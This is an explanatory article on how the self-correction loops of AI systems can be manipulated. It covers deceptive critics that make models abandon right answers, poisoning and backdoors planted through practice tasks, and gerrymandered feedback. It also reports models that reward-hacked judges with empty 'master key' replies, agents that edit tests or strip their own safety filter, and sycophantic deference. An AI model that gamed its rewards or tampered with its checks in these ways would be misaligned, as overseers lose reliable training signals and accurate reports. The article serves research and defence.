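# Attacks on the self-correction of AI systems

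## How AI systems correct themselves and where an attacker can interfere

Attacks on the self-correction of AI systems try to manipulate the information a system uses to learn what it got wrong. Most systems that write text or code run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce new text on request. Developers improve these models by showing them their errors, and many systems keep collecting corrections after release. The corrections come from users, paid raters, automatic tests, other models and the system's own review of its work. Anyone who can influence one of these sources has some influence over what the system treats as right, often without breaking into any computer system.

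*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-correction" only for a model revising a response at the time of answering, possibly with help from tools or reference material. A wider use of the term also covers the notes a system keeps for later and the retraining of the model itself. These later stages matter to an attacker because a correction from a single conversation can end up as training data.

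### One loop and its parts

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) follows a coding assistant as it fixes a bug. A user describes the bug. The assistant writes a patch (a small change to the program) and runs the project's tests on it. It reads the error messages, criticises its own patch in words and writes a second version. Later, the developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them, which makes it more likely to write the kind of patch that worked.

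The *producer* in this loop is the model that writes the patch. The *checker* is whatever examines the patch, here the program that runs the tests and then the model again as critic (a model or person that says in words what is wrong with an output). The *standard* defines what counts as an error. Here it is the test suite, a list of inputs with their correct outputs. The *signal* is what the checker sends back, such as a pass or a fail, an error message or a paragraph of criticism. An *update rule* turns the signal into a change, and can be as simple as "rewrite the patch if a test fails" or as complicated as a training algorithm. The *store* is where the change is kept, such as the draft, a file of notes or the model itself. A *correction loop* is the whole cycle, in which the checker compares a system's output with a standard and the result changes the output, the memory or the model.

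Some checkers deserve much more trust than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "verifier" for a checker that comes with a guarantee, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and "judge" for a learned or prompted model that scores outputs without a guarantee. The paper also points out that self-improvement is meaningless without an evaluator that defines "better". A checker that looks for errors gives a false positive when it reports an error in a right answer, and a false negative when it lets a wrong answer through.

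Even a test suite can accept incorrect code. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, gives the example of a function that should return any requested Fibonacci number and is tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that stored only the three expected answers would pass every test but be useless for most other inputs. Passing the public tests is therefore necessary for correct code but not sufficient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the premise that a failed check is fairly good evidence of a bad solution, while a passed check is much weaker evidence of a good one.

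### Three time scales of correction

The smallest kind of correction changes one answer. Kamoi and colleagues divide this process into an initial response, feedback and refinement. The feedback can come from the model itself, a tool such as a code runner, a web search, a person or a reference answer. The correction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Its effect normally disappears with the conversation, so a bad correction spoils one piece of work.

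A lesson stored in memory lasts longer. Many agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, finish a task by writing a reflection on what went right or wrong, for use in later attempts. Tayal and colleagues distinguish between memory entries that are raw logs, general rules that the agent derives from those logs, and reusable skills. The agent retrieves these entries for similar tasks, so a false lesson can mislead it repeatedly. A person who notices the false lesson can still delete it from the file.

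Changes to the weights have the widest effect, because every later conversation uses the new weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot undo a weight change as precisely as an edit to text. They can restore an older copy of the model, but they then lose both the good and the bad corrections made since.

A system can act on the same diagnosis at any of these depths. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, imagine a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to run the tests may apply only to the current submission, or it may be added to the agent's standing instructions and affect every later task. The agent may instead revise the rule that selects training examples so that more of them contain a corrected mistake of this type, which changes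 how later versions learn.

In the scheme of Lin and colleagues, a correction made in a passing exchange becomes part of a system's lasting state when it is proposed as a change, evaluated and committed. A bad input that passes the evaluation remains after the person who supplied it has gone. They conclude that a user may be able to cause, in a single conversation, the kind of permanent corruption that otherwise requires access to the developer's supply of data, models and tools.

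### How a signal changes the weights

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. In Lambert's example, a thermostat learns to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought reward and ends up heating when the room is cold. The reward measures how well it did, but nobody shows it the right action. If its sensor read five degrees too high, the thermostat would learn just as smoothly but would hold the room at about 65 degrees.

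For a language model, the "action" is a whole answer, and for most requests no sensor can measure its quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgment instead. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference feedback, which is a set of labels that mark the better of two responses or rate a single response as good or bad. They use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The training formula links the odds of one response beating another to the difference between their scores. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, too much of this training leads to answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

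Developers can do without the reward model when a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs unit tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some versions give partial credit for each test that passes. Lambert mentions that such training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. This repetition also matters for security, because a faulty reference answer can affect training each time its problem is repeated.

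Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of responses as RLHF but skips the separate reward model and the trial and error. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. Lambert's derivation shows that the adjustment is larger when a label contradicts what the model has learned so far in training. A single false label among many similar true ones therefore changes the model more than any one of the true labels does, although the true labels together may outweigh it.

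### Who can touch what

An ordinary user can write requests, dispute an answer and press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These actions give the user more influence if the system saves what users tell it or trains on their votes, but a user cannot always know whether it does.

Raters directly control the signal that the developer has chosen to learn from. A dishonest rater can corrupt it without technical skill by marking worse responses as better. A rater's influence depends mostly on how many labels they supply and how many others judge the same items.

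An attacker who writes content that the system reads, such as a web page, a document or shared code, can influence the producer and the critic at once. The attacker is in an even stronger position if the system takes practice tasks from public sources. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a limited number of tasks to an agent's practice set and writes the instruction and reference answer for each. This attacker knows how the agent learns from practice but cannot see the underlying model or the lessons the agent draws.

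This is a case of poisoning, in which an attacker adds chosen examples or labels to a system's training data to change what it learns. The attacker is also trying to create a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a certain cue is present. The attacker later adds the cue to an otherwise normal task. Backdoors are hard to detect because a test without the cue may show nothing unusual. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists backdoor poisoning alongside targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants a wrong result on specific cases.

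Whoever organises feedback collection can manipulate the feedback without a single false label. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two participants, Alice and Bob, who can each judge one response. Past judgments suggest that Alice is stricter about health and Bob is stricter about politics. The organiser can make two "unsafe" verdicts more likely by giving Alice the health response and Bob the political one, rather than the reverse. Both participants answer honestly and do the same amount of work under either assignment.

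The system being trained can also interfere with its own correction. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that earned it in a way nobody intended. In reward hacking, the system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task, for example by writing the function with three memorised Fibonacci numbers. In reward tampering, it changes the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the tests. The system can do either without malice if it has the opportunity, and a coding agent with permission to change any file in a project has ample opportunity. Lin and colleagues add two positions from which an outsider can act: suppliers of ready-made models and tools, and other agents that exchange messages with the target.

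### Attack and accident

Much of what goes wrong in correction loops happens without an attacker who wants a particular outcome. A tired rater may click the wrong button, or a reference answer may contain a typing error. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use from their taxonomy, while Lin and colleagues include them as structural threats without an external adversary. One of their examples is an agent that removes its own safety filter while rewriting itself.

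Accidental errors in feedback are worth including because an update rule treats a wrong label the same way whatever the motive of the person who gave it. If an accidental error has changed a system's behaviour, a deliberate error of the same form could change it too. However, an accident does not show that an outsider could reach the same input or steer the result towards a chosen end. It may also understate the danger, because accidental errors often cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every error push the system in the same direction.

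### Corrupted signals and moved standards

An attacker can make Lambert's thermostat keep the room cold by warming the sensor or turning down the dial. Warming the sensor corrupts the signal by making the reading false, though the target is still 70 degrees. Turning down the dial leaves the reading accurate but changes the standard, which is the target itself. In the coding loop, a false failure report on a good patch corrupts the signal, while an edit to the expected output in the test file changes the standard. *LoopTrap* (2026), on attacks that keep an agent working on a task it could have ended, makes a similar distinction between manipulating the assessment of progress and manipulating what counts as completion.

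The difference between a corrupted signal and a changed standard matters most to the auditor who has to find the fault. An auditor can expose a corrupted signal by independently checking the same answer against the same standard. If the standard itself has been changed, repeated checks will all agree because each applies the new standard correctly, so the auditor needs a separate record of the intended standard. Pu and colleagues warn of the same difficulty in systems that revise their own evaluation criteria, where a rising score may reflect a change in what the system measures rather than a gain in ability.

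With human feedback, it is harder to distinguish corrupting the signal from changing the standard, because the standard is itself a set of judgments. A rater who votes against their own opinion corrupts the signal, while an organiser who changes which people judge which items changes the standard, even though every vote is sincere. A corrupted signal can also become a corrupted standard. False labels are corrupted signals while developers train a reward model on them, but once that training ends, the reward model becomes the standard for the language model, and scoring that follows it exactly will pass on the error.

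### What an attacker wants

An attacker may aim to make the system learn something false. The attacker gets a wrong answer accepted or inserts a bad lesson, and the self-correction loop keeps it as if it were an improvement.

An attacker may also want to stop the system from learning something true. They can do this by having correct answers marked as wrong until the system stops giving them, or by getting good examples removed before training. This is probably the hardest aim to detect, because the system fails to improve but shows no strange new behaviour.

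The remaining aim is to make the system reject harmless material. The natural target is a learned defence, meaning a filter or classifier that developers retrain on the attacks it meets. Such a checker looks for attacks rather than errors, so a false positive here is a harmless request that gets blocked. If an attacker can make the filter associate some ordinary feature of language with danger, it will block innocent users' requests that contain that feature. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, this falls under availability (whether a service keeps working), whereas false learning is mainly a matter of integrity (whether its behaviour stays correct).

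The table goes through the coding loop part by part.

| Part of the loop | In the coding example | How someone can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The model that writes the patch | Put misleading text where the model will read it, or supply a model with a backdoor |
| Checker | The test runner and the critic | Submit work that exploits its blind spots, or mislead the critic |
| Standard | The test suite and its expected outputs | Edit the tests, plant false reference answers, or choose who judges what |
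| Signal | Pass or fail, error messages, criticism, ratings | Report a right answer as wrong or a wrong one as right |
| Update rule | The instruction to revise, or the training algorithm | Influence which examples it selects and how often it repeats them |
| Store | The draft, the notes and the weights | Get a false lesson saved, or a true one deleted |

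## Misleading criticism while a model revises an answer

In the shortest correction loop, a critic points out errors in a single answer and a model rewrites it. If the critic objects to a correct answer, the objection does harm only if the model abandons that answer, as models have done in many experiments.

### Generate, criticise and revise

Two methods from 2023 made this procedure popular. In Self-Refine, one language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, without further training. Reflexion applies the idea to agents and also stores the criticism for later attempts. Both methods are based on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

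Kamoi and colleagues examined the evidence for this assumption and found that many studies had made revision look better than it was. In Self-Refine's tests, the model wrote some of its first drafts under poor instructions or after seeing wrongly labelled examples, which left easy mistakes for revision to fix. In one of Reflexion's tests, the feedback came from comparing the answer with the reference answer, which nobody has in real use. A third method stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the reference, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. In their survey of work up to May 2024, they found no major study in which simply asking a model to criticise its own work improved its best first answers on general tasks.

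Revision worked in exceptional cases where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Revision also worked when reliable feedback came from outside, such as from a program that runs code, and when developers had trained models on large collections of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is producing reliable criticism, since models can usually act on it once they have it.

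*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes a more favourable view of self-correction and attributes much of its failure to how people word the request to revise. It compares a neutral request with one that encourages the model to change its answer, and treats the extra changes under the second request as random. Random changes make a model that is usually right less accurate, because most of the answers they alter were correct.

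### Two rates decide whether revision helps

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn this into a simple model with two states, correct and incorrect. The error-correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that revision puts right. The error-introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that revision spoils. If a share *p* of the answers is right at the start, the share after one round is

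*p*(1 − EIR) + (1 − *p*)ECR.

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision corrects. Accuracy rises only if ECR/EIR is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and its ECR is 50%. Revision then repairs five of the ten wrong answers. Accuracy stays at 90% if revision also spoils five of the 90 right answers, an EIR of about 5.6%. At an EIR of 20%, revision spoils 18 right answers while repairing five wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 77%. An attacker can therefore lower accuracy by raising the EIR, without preventing any repairs.

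The more accurate a model is before revision, the lower its EIR must be for revision to help. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting to show that at a starting accuracy of 95%, even a perfect ECR cannot make up for an EIR above about 5.3%. *BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking mathematical answers, corrected 40.3% of 647 wrong answers and spoiled 4.1% of 543 right ones, a net gain of 239 correct answers. At the same two rates, a model that began at 90% accuracy would gain less than half a percentage point, and one that began at 95% would lose nearly two.

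Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which hides how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones. In a well-known 2024 experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich points out that it must have made this change to at least eight right answers and could have made it to as many as 17, depending on how many of its nine wrong answers it corrected.

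If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches ECR/(ECR + EIR) regardless of where it started. In the example with an EIR of 20%, it drops from 90% to 77%, then to 73%, and settles at about 71%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula of the same form, in which the distance to a final level shrinks by a constant factor each round. In practice, the rates can change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models checking their own work became less and less able to recognise the correct answers among those still being revised, although their revisions fixed more answers than they broke overall.

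*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the damage from revision into the chance that a checker flags a correct claim and the chance that redoing the claim then makes it wrong. An attacker can therefore raise the EIR by getting more correct claims flagged or by supplying material that makes the revised claims more likely to be wrong.

Reitich's experiments show that added material can strongly affect a model's answers even without an attacker. Meta's Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with a worked solution from a Mistral model that was much weaker on these problems. With Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, a model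 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the program, and 100 when also given material from another model.

### Critics that set out to mislead

Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested deliberate attacks by varying the intent and knowledge of the critic, which they call a "judge". A constructive critic is meant to help, a hypercritical one calls every answer wrong, and a malicious one objects only when the answer is right. A critic without knowledge can only express doubt in stock phrases. One that relies on what it learned in training can argue plausibly and invent studies or statistics, while one with web access can quote real sources.

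The experiments focus on hypercritical and malicious critics. In most of them, the same model served as both critic and answerer, and the answering model had instructions to assess the feedback critically and change its answer only if the feedback warranted it. The results therefore apply to a system already instructed to be cautious about feedback.

One round of baseless criticism lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 96.5% to 76.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, fell only from 98% to 93%.

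Critics that invented evidence either cited made-up research in a scholarly tone or used conversational persuasion and leading questions. Because a malicious critic leaves wrong answers alone, the EIR follows directly from the accuracy after its criticism. The table gives the share of right answers that each model abandoned, calculated from the accuracies in the study.

| Questions | GPT-4o, scholarly critic | GPT-4o, persuasive critic | o4-mini, scholarly critic | o4-mini, persuasive critic |
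|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 45% | 36% | 3% | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 58% | 60% | 15% | 21% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 36% | 45% | 20% | 39% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 63% | 54% | 7% | 21% |

Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two styles across the models, but with o4-mini the persuasive critic did more damage on every set of questions. o4-mini's training may have made it better at dismissing an invented statistic than at withstanding a series of doubts about its reasoning.

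A stronger critic also does more damage. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.3% to 68.0% on ARC-Challenge when a second copy of the model played a hypercritical scholar. It fell to 60.4% when the critic was GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

Hypercritical feedback can accidentally help, since it also challenges wrong answers. Under the persuasive version of this feedback, GPT-4o corrected 70.8% of its initial mistakes on ARC-Challenge. But only about 3.5% of its first answers were wrong, so these corrections could add little to its accuracy.

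Ming and colleagues built a test set called WAFER-QA for critics with web access. For each of many existing questions, an agent searched the web three times for evidence for a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the question only if every search found plausible evidence. This left 574 questions that come with a passage containing the answer and 708 that do not.

One question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer is plastic soda bottles. The critic argues for aluminium cans, citing a refinery that turns crude oil into a form of coke used in aluminium smelting. The source is real and the fact is relevant, but it does not make cans the best answer.

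Under this kind of criticism, accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the stronger models, but not for o4-mini. Part of the fall on the 708 questions without a passage may reflect real ambiguity, because some of the alternative answers are defensible. Ming and colleagues checked this by allowing models to give several answers or to say that the question was ambiguous. The models did so in only 8% to 15% of cases against a malicious critic. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the similar losses on the other 574 questions, where the passage settles the answer. The question set can't be used to estimate how often an attacker could find such evidence, because the researchers discarded every question for which the search failed.

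Over four rounds with a hypercritical critic, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 fell and rose again, and a common sequence of answers to a single question was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. Someone who controls only the number of rounds in such a loop could influence which answer the user receives. The most common sequences for o4-mini did not switch like this.

### Why models give up right answers

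The usual explanation for this deference is that models learn it from human approval. People often prefer responses that agree with them, and reward models often score such responses higher. Training on these judgments would produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They compared copies from before and after preference training on three tests of sycophancy. The earlier copies, trained only to predict text and imitate example answers, already scored at least 92% as high as the later ones. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

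One of the three tests measures how often a model abandons a right answer when a user disputes it. All three models did worst on this test before any training in following instructions. Tülu 3, for example, abandoned right answers 59.0% of the time at that point, 50.9% after it had learned to imitate example answers, and 45.7% at the end of training. Human approval does not seem to be the main source of deference in these models, though it may well reinforce it in some systems. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger commercial models may have developed differently.

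Models can also change a right answer when nobody has offered a reason to. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed the answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar request on several models, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed 58.8% of its right answers, GPT-4o 11.3% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 7.9%. Over ten rounds, the older GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

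To find out why, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly Llama models leaned towards the right answer at each stage of their internal processing. In Llama 3 8B, asking "are you sure?" had almost the same effect as saying "you are wrong". The researchers also removed parts of the conversation to measure each part's influence on the final answer. The request to revise was most often the strongest influence when a model overturned a right answer. When a model kept its first answer, that answer was never the strongest influence. Repeating the original question after the criticism reduced the failures, which fits the idea that the latest message had drawn attention away from the question.

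Real but selected evidence works differently, because the purpose of revision is to change answers in response to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that abandons a right answer without new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A critic that quotes genuine sources for a false conclusion exploits the second behaviour, because the model sees only the passages the critic chose. As the paper's title indicates, training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at learning from evidence, so a lower EIR may come with a lower ECR.

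### How far the weakness has shrunk

Newer reasoning models resist simple pressure much better, although they differ greatly from one another. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine of them on multiple-choice questions that they had first answered correctly. For each question, the models faced eight rounds of pressure in random order, including simple doubt, insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. Seven of the nine averaged 95% to 99% accuracy across these rounds, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

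The models differ more in the share of questions on which they gave up the right answer at least once. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so on 33 of 578 questions (6%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%) and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664 (52%). Most of these models later returned to the right answer, usually after two or more wrong rounds, so a user who stopped the conversation in between would have left with a wrong answer.

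Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to self-doubt and social conformity. These categories depend heavily on the type of message. Social conformity covers three of the eight messages, one of which pretends to agree with the model while naming a wrong answer. A separate category covers the one message where the user openly proposes a wrong answer. That message accounts for 155 failures, while the three social conformity messages average about 112 each, and it had the highest or second-highest success rate against every model. An attacker with a single attempt would probably do better naming a specific wrong answer than claiming that most people disagree.

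The researchers also tried adding the model's confidence in its earlier answers to the conversation, a defence that had worked on older models. It did not help the reasoning models, whose confidence averaged 93.5% and barely differed between right and wrong answers. In a test on GPT-5.1, random confidence values worked slightly better than the real ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven more recent models in about 760,000 trials. They compared each trial with an otherwise identical one in which the user did not push back, to subtract the changes that happen anyway. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers. For the other models, the effect depended heavily on the kind of pressure. A user who stated the opposite opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while a user who mildly questioned the answer changed them by only 5.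 Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the question. A model may therefore pass a test that uses one kind of pressure and fail a test that uses another.

The models were also about 40 points easier to move on questions they answered inconsistently when asked repeatedly than on questions they always answered the same way. An attacker who can choose the question will therefore get better results than an average score suggests. These figures come from moral dilemmas without an agreed right answer, so they measure how easily a model changes its position rather than how much accuracy it loses. Most of the models ran without visible reasoning. In a separate arithmetic test, Huang and Zhang found one model that recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

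Baseless pressure is thus now a minor problem for the most stable models but still a serious one for others. However, most of the newer tests use short challenges without sources, so they don't show whether the same models would withstand WAFER-QA's critics, which back their criticism with web evidence. Recent models also don't always benefit from revision when there is no misleading criticism. In Liu and Meng's tests, GPT-5 lost accuracy when it repeatedly reviewed its own work, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points. The models that avoided a loss had an EIR below 0.5%. For the older GPT-4o-mini, an instruction to verify the answer before changing it reduced the EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

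### When the feedback is honest and exact

A low EIR only prevents damage. To improve through revision, a model must also use correct feedback well, and some models do this badly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. The average success rate ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

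Differences in the first drafts do not explain this gap. When several models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the models it was compared with. Model size does not explain the gap either, since Llama 3.1 8B also did better overall than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. One of the other Qwen3 models typically left its word count unchanged when the program told it to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word, which an observer could mistake for the effect of a misleading critic.

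These results qualify the view that models can generally act on reliable feedback. They also matter for security, because the fewer mistakes a model corrects, the fewer errors an attacker needs to introduce to make revision harmful. If the model in the earlier example corrected 10% of its mistakes instead of 50%, an attacker would need to push its EIR above 1.1% rather than 5.6%.

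## Automated judges that reward wrong answers

A wrong verdict used as a training reward does more lasting damage than misleading criticism of a single answer. The programs that check answers in RLVR often reject right answers written in an unexpected form, and they can't grade answers that are explanations. Many developers therefore replace them with a judge model.

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model tends to change the kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers.

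### From verdict to reward

The judge receives a question, the reference answer and the response of the model in training. It is instructed to compare the final answer in the response with the reference and to output only yes or no. The training software converts yes to a reward of 1 and no to 0. A false positive here is a false acceptance, meaning that the judge marks a wrong answer as right.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to get its responses marked correct without answering the questions. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. Its responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the same short heading, of the kind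 that normally precedes a solution. The judge marked about 90% of the model's responses as correct. The model had found this trick by trial and error, without anyone attacking the system.

The researchers then submitted ten such inputs, which they call "master keys", each as a complete response. Four contain no words, and the other six announce a solution in one of four languages but give none of it. The questions came from five test sets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics from primary school to olympiad level. None of the inputs contains an answer, so every "yes" verdict is a false acceptance.

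On one of the general sets, Qwen2.5 72B accepted one of the phrases for 67% of the questions. The strongest proprietary judges did much better on the same test, with 3.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They were less reliable on other tests, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a wordless input for 57.7% of the questions in a set of high-school mathematics problems. The table gives the results for all twelve judges, including the two Master-RM models that the researchers built to fix the problem.

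| Judge | Type | Average false acceptance | Highest rate for one input on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | General-purpose | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | General-purpose | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General-purpose | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained as a judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General-purpose | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General-purpose | 12.4% | 57.7% |
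| General-Verifier | Trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | General-purpose | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | Trained as a judge | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | Trained as a judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These general-purpose models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. But ordinary tests of judging did not reveal the weakness, and that lesson is more likely to last. Qwen2.5 72B correctly judged 94.3% of the responses in VerifyBench, a test of judges with human-checked labels, which is close to o1's 95.7%. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a similar result with another judge. Removing a program that checked part of the judge's work left its accuracy on regular responses at about 95%, but raised its false acceptance of responses without a final answer to 15.1%.

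### Why an empty reply can win

Suppose a model solves 40% of its practice problems and the judge grades every honest attempt correctly. An honest attempt then earns 0.40 on average. If the judge accepts empty replies, which attempt no answer, on 67% of the problems, they earn 0.67 on average.

Training algorithms typically compare each reward with an average over other responses. If a share *e* of the replies are empty, the average reward is

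0.40(1 − *e*) + 0.67*e* = 0.40 + 0.27*e*.

An empty reply beats this average by 0.27(1 − *e*), and an honest attempt falls short of it by 0.27*e*. The first few empty replies therefore get the strongest encouragement, and honest attempts become less worthwhile as empty replies spread. A correct solution still earns 1, but when the model can't solve a problem, it can always write an empty reply instead.

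The incentive to submit an empty reply depends on the model as well as the judge. Once a model solves more than 67% of the problems, honest attempts earn more reward than empty replies. With a judge that accepts only 6% of empty replies, honest attempts earn more for almost any useful model, though perhaps not on the hardest problems. These comparisons assume that the judge rejects failed attempts. If it accepted 45% of them, an honest attempt would earn 0.67 and the empty reply would lose its advantage.

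Training can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. The outcome was very different when the checker accepted any response containing a certain word.

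One such word was a polite opening. The model learned to begin with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but it stopped improving early because nearly everything it wrote earned a reward. Another was the name of a programming language. The model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming word. A version of the error that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it gave the model too little advantage.

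Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the model already used it, so an average error rate measured before training is a poor guide. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from the studies they reviewed. In one, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by less than four percentage points.

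More complicated agents can also find such tricks. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test environment for agents, describes using the environment's judge to reward an agent in training. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

### Larger judges and repeated votes

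Zhao and colleagues found that using a larger judge often made the problem worse. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The smallest accepted the fewest master keys, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with human graders' verdicts. Models with 7 or 14 billion weights offered the best compromise, and false acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

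The researchers suspect that a large judge solves the question and compares the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the response. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) present this as the root cause, but the evidence is partial. When Zhao and colleagues hid the question from Qwen2.5 72B, its average false acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on the high-school mathematics problems and from 87.6% to zero on the primary-school ones. On one of the general sets, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Hiding the question is a poor general solution because a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

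They also had judges reason step by step before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. The Llama judges mostly improved. Because the experiment combined reasoning and voting, it can't separate their effects.

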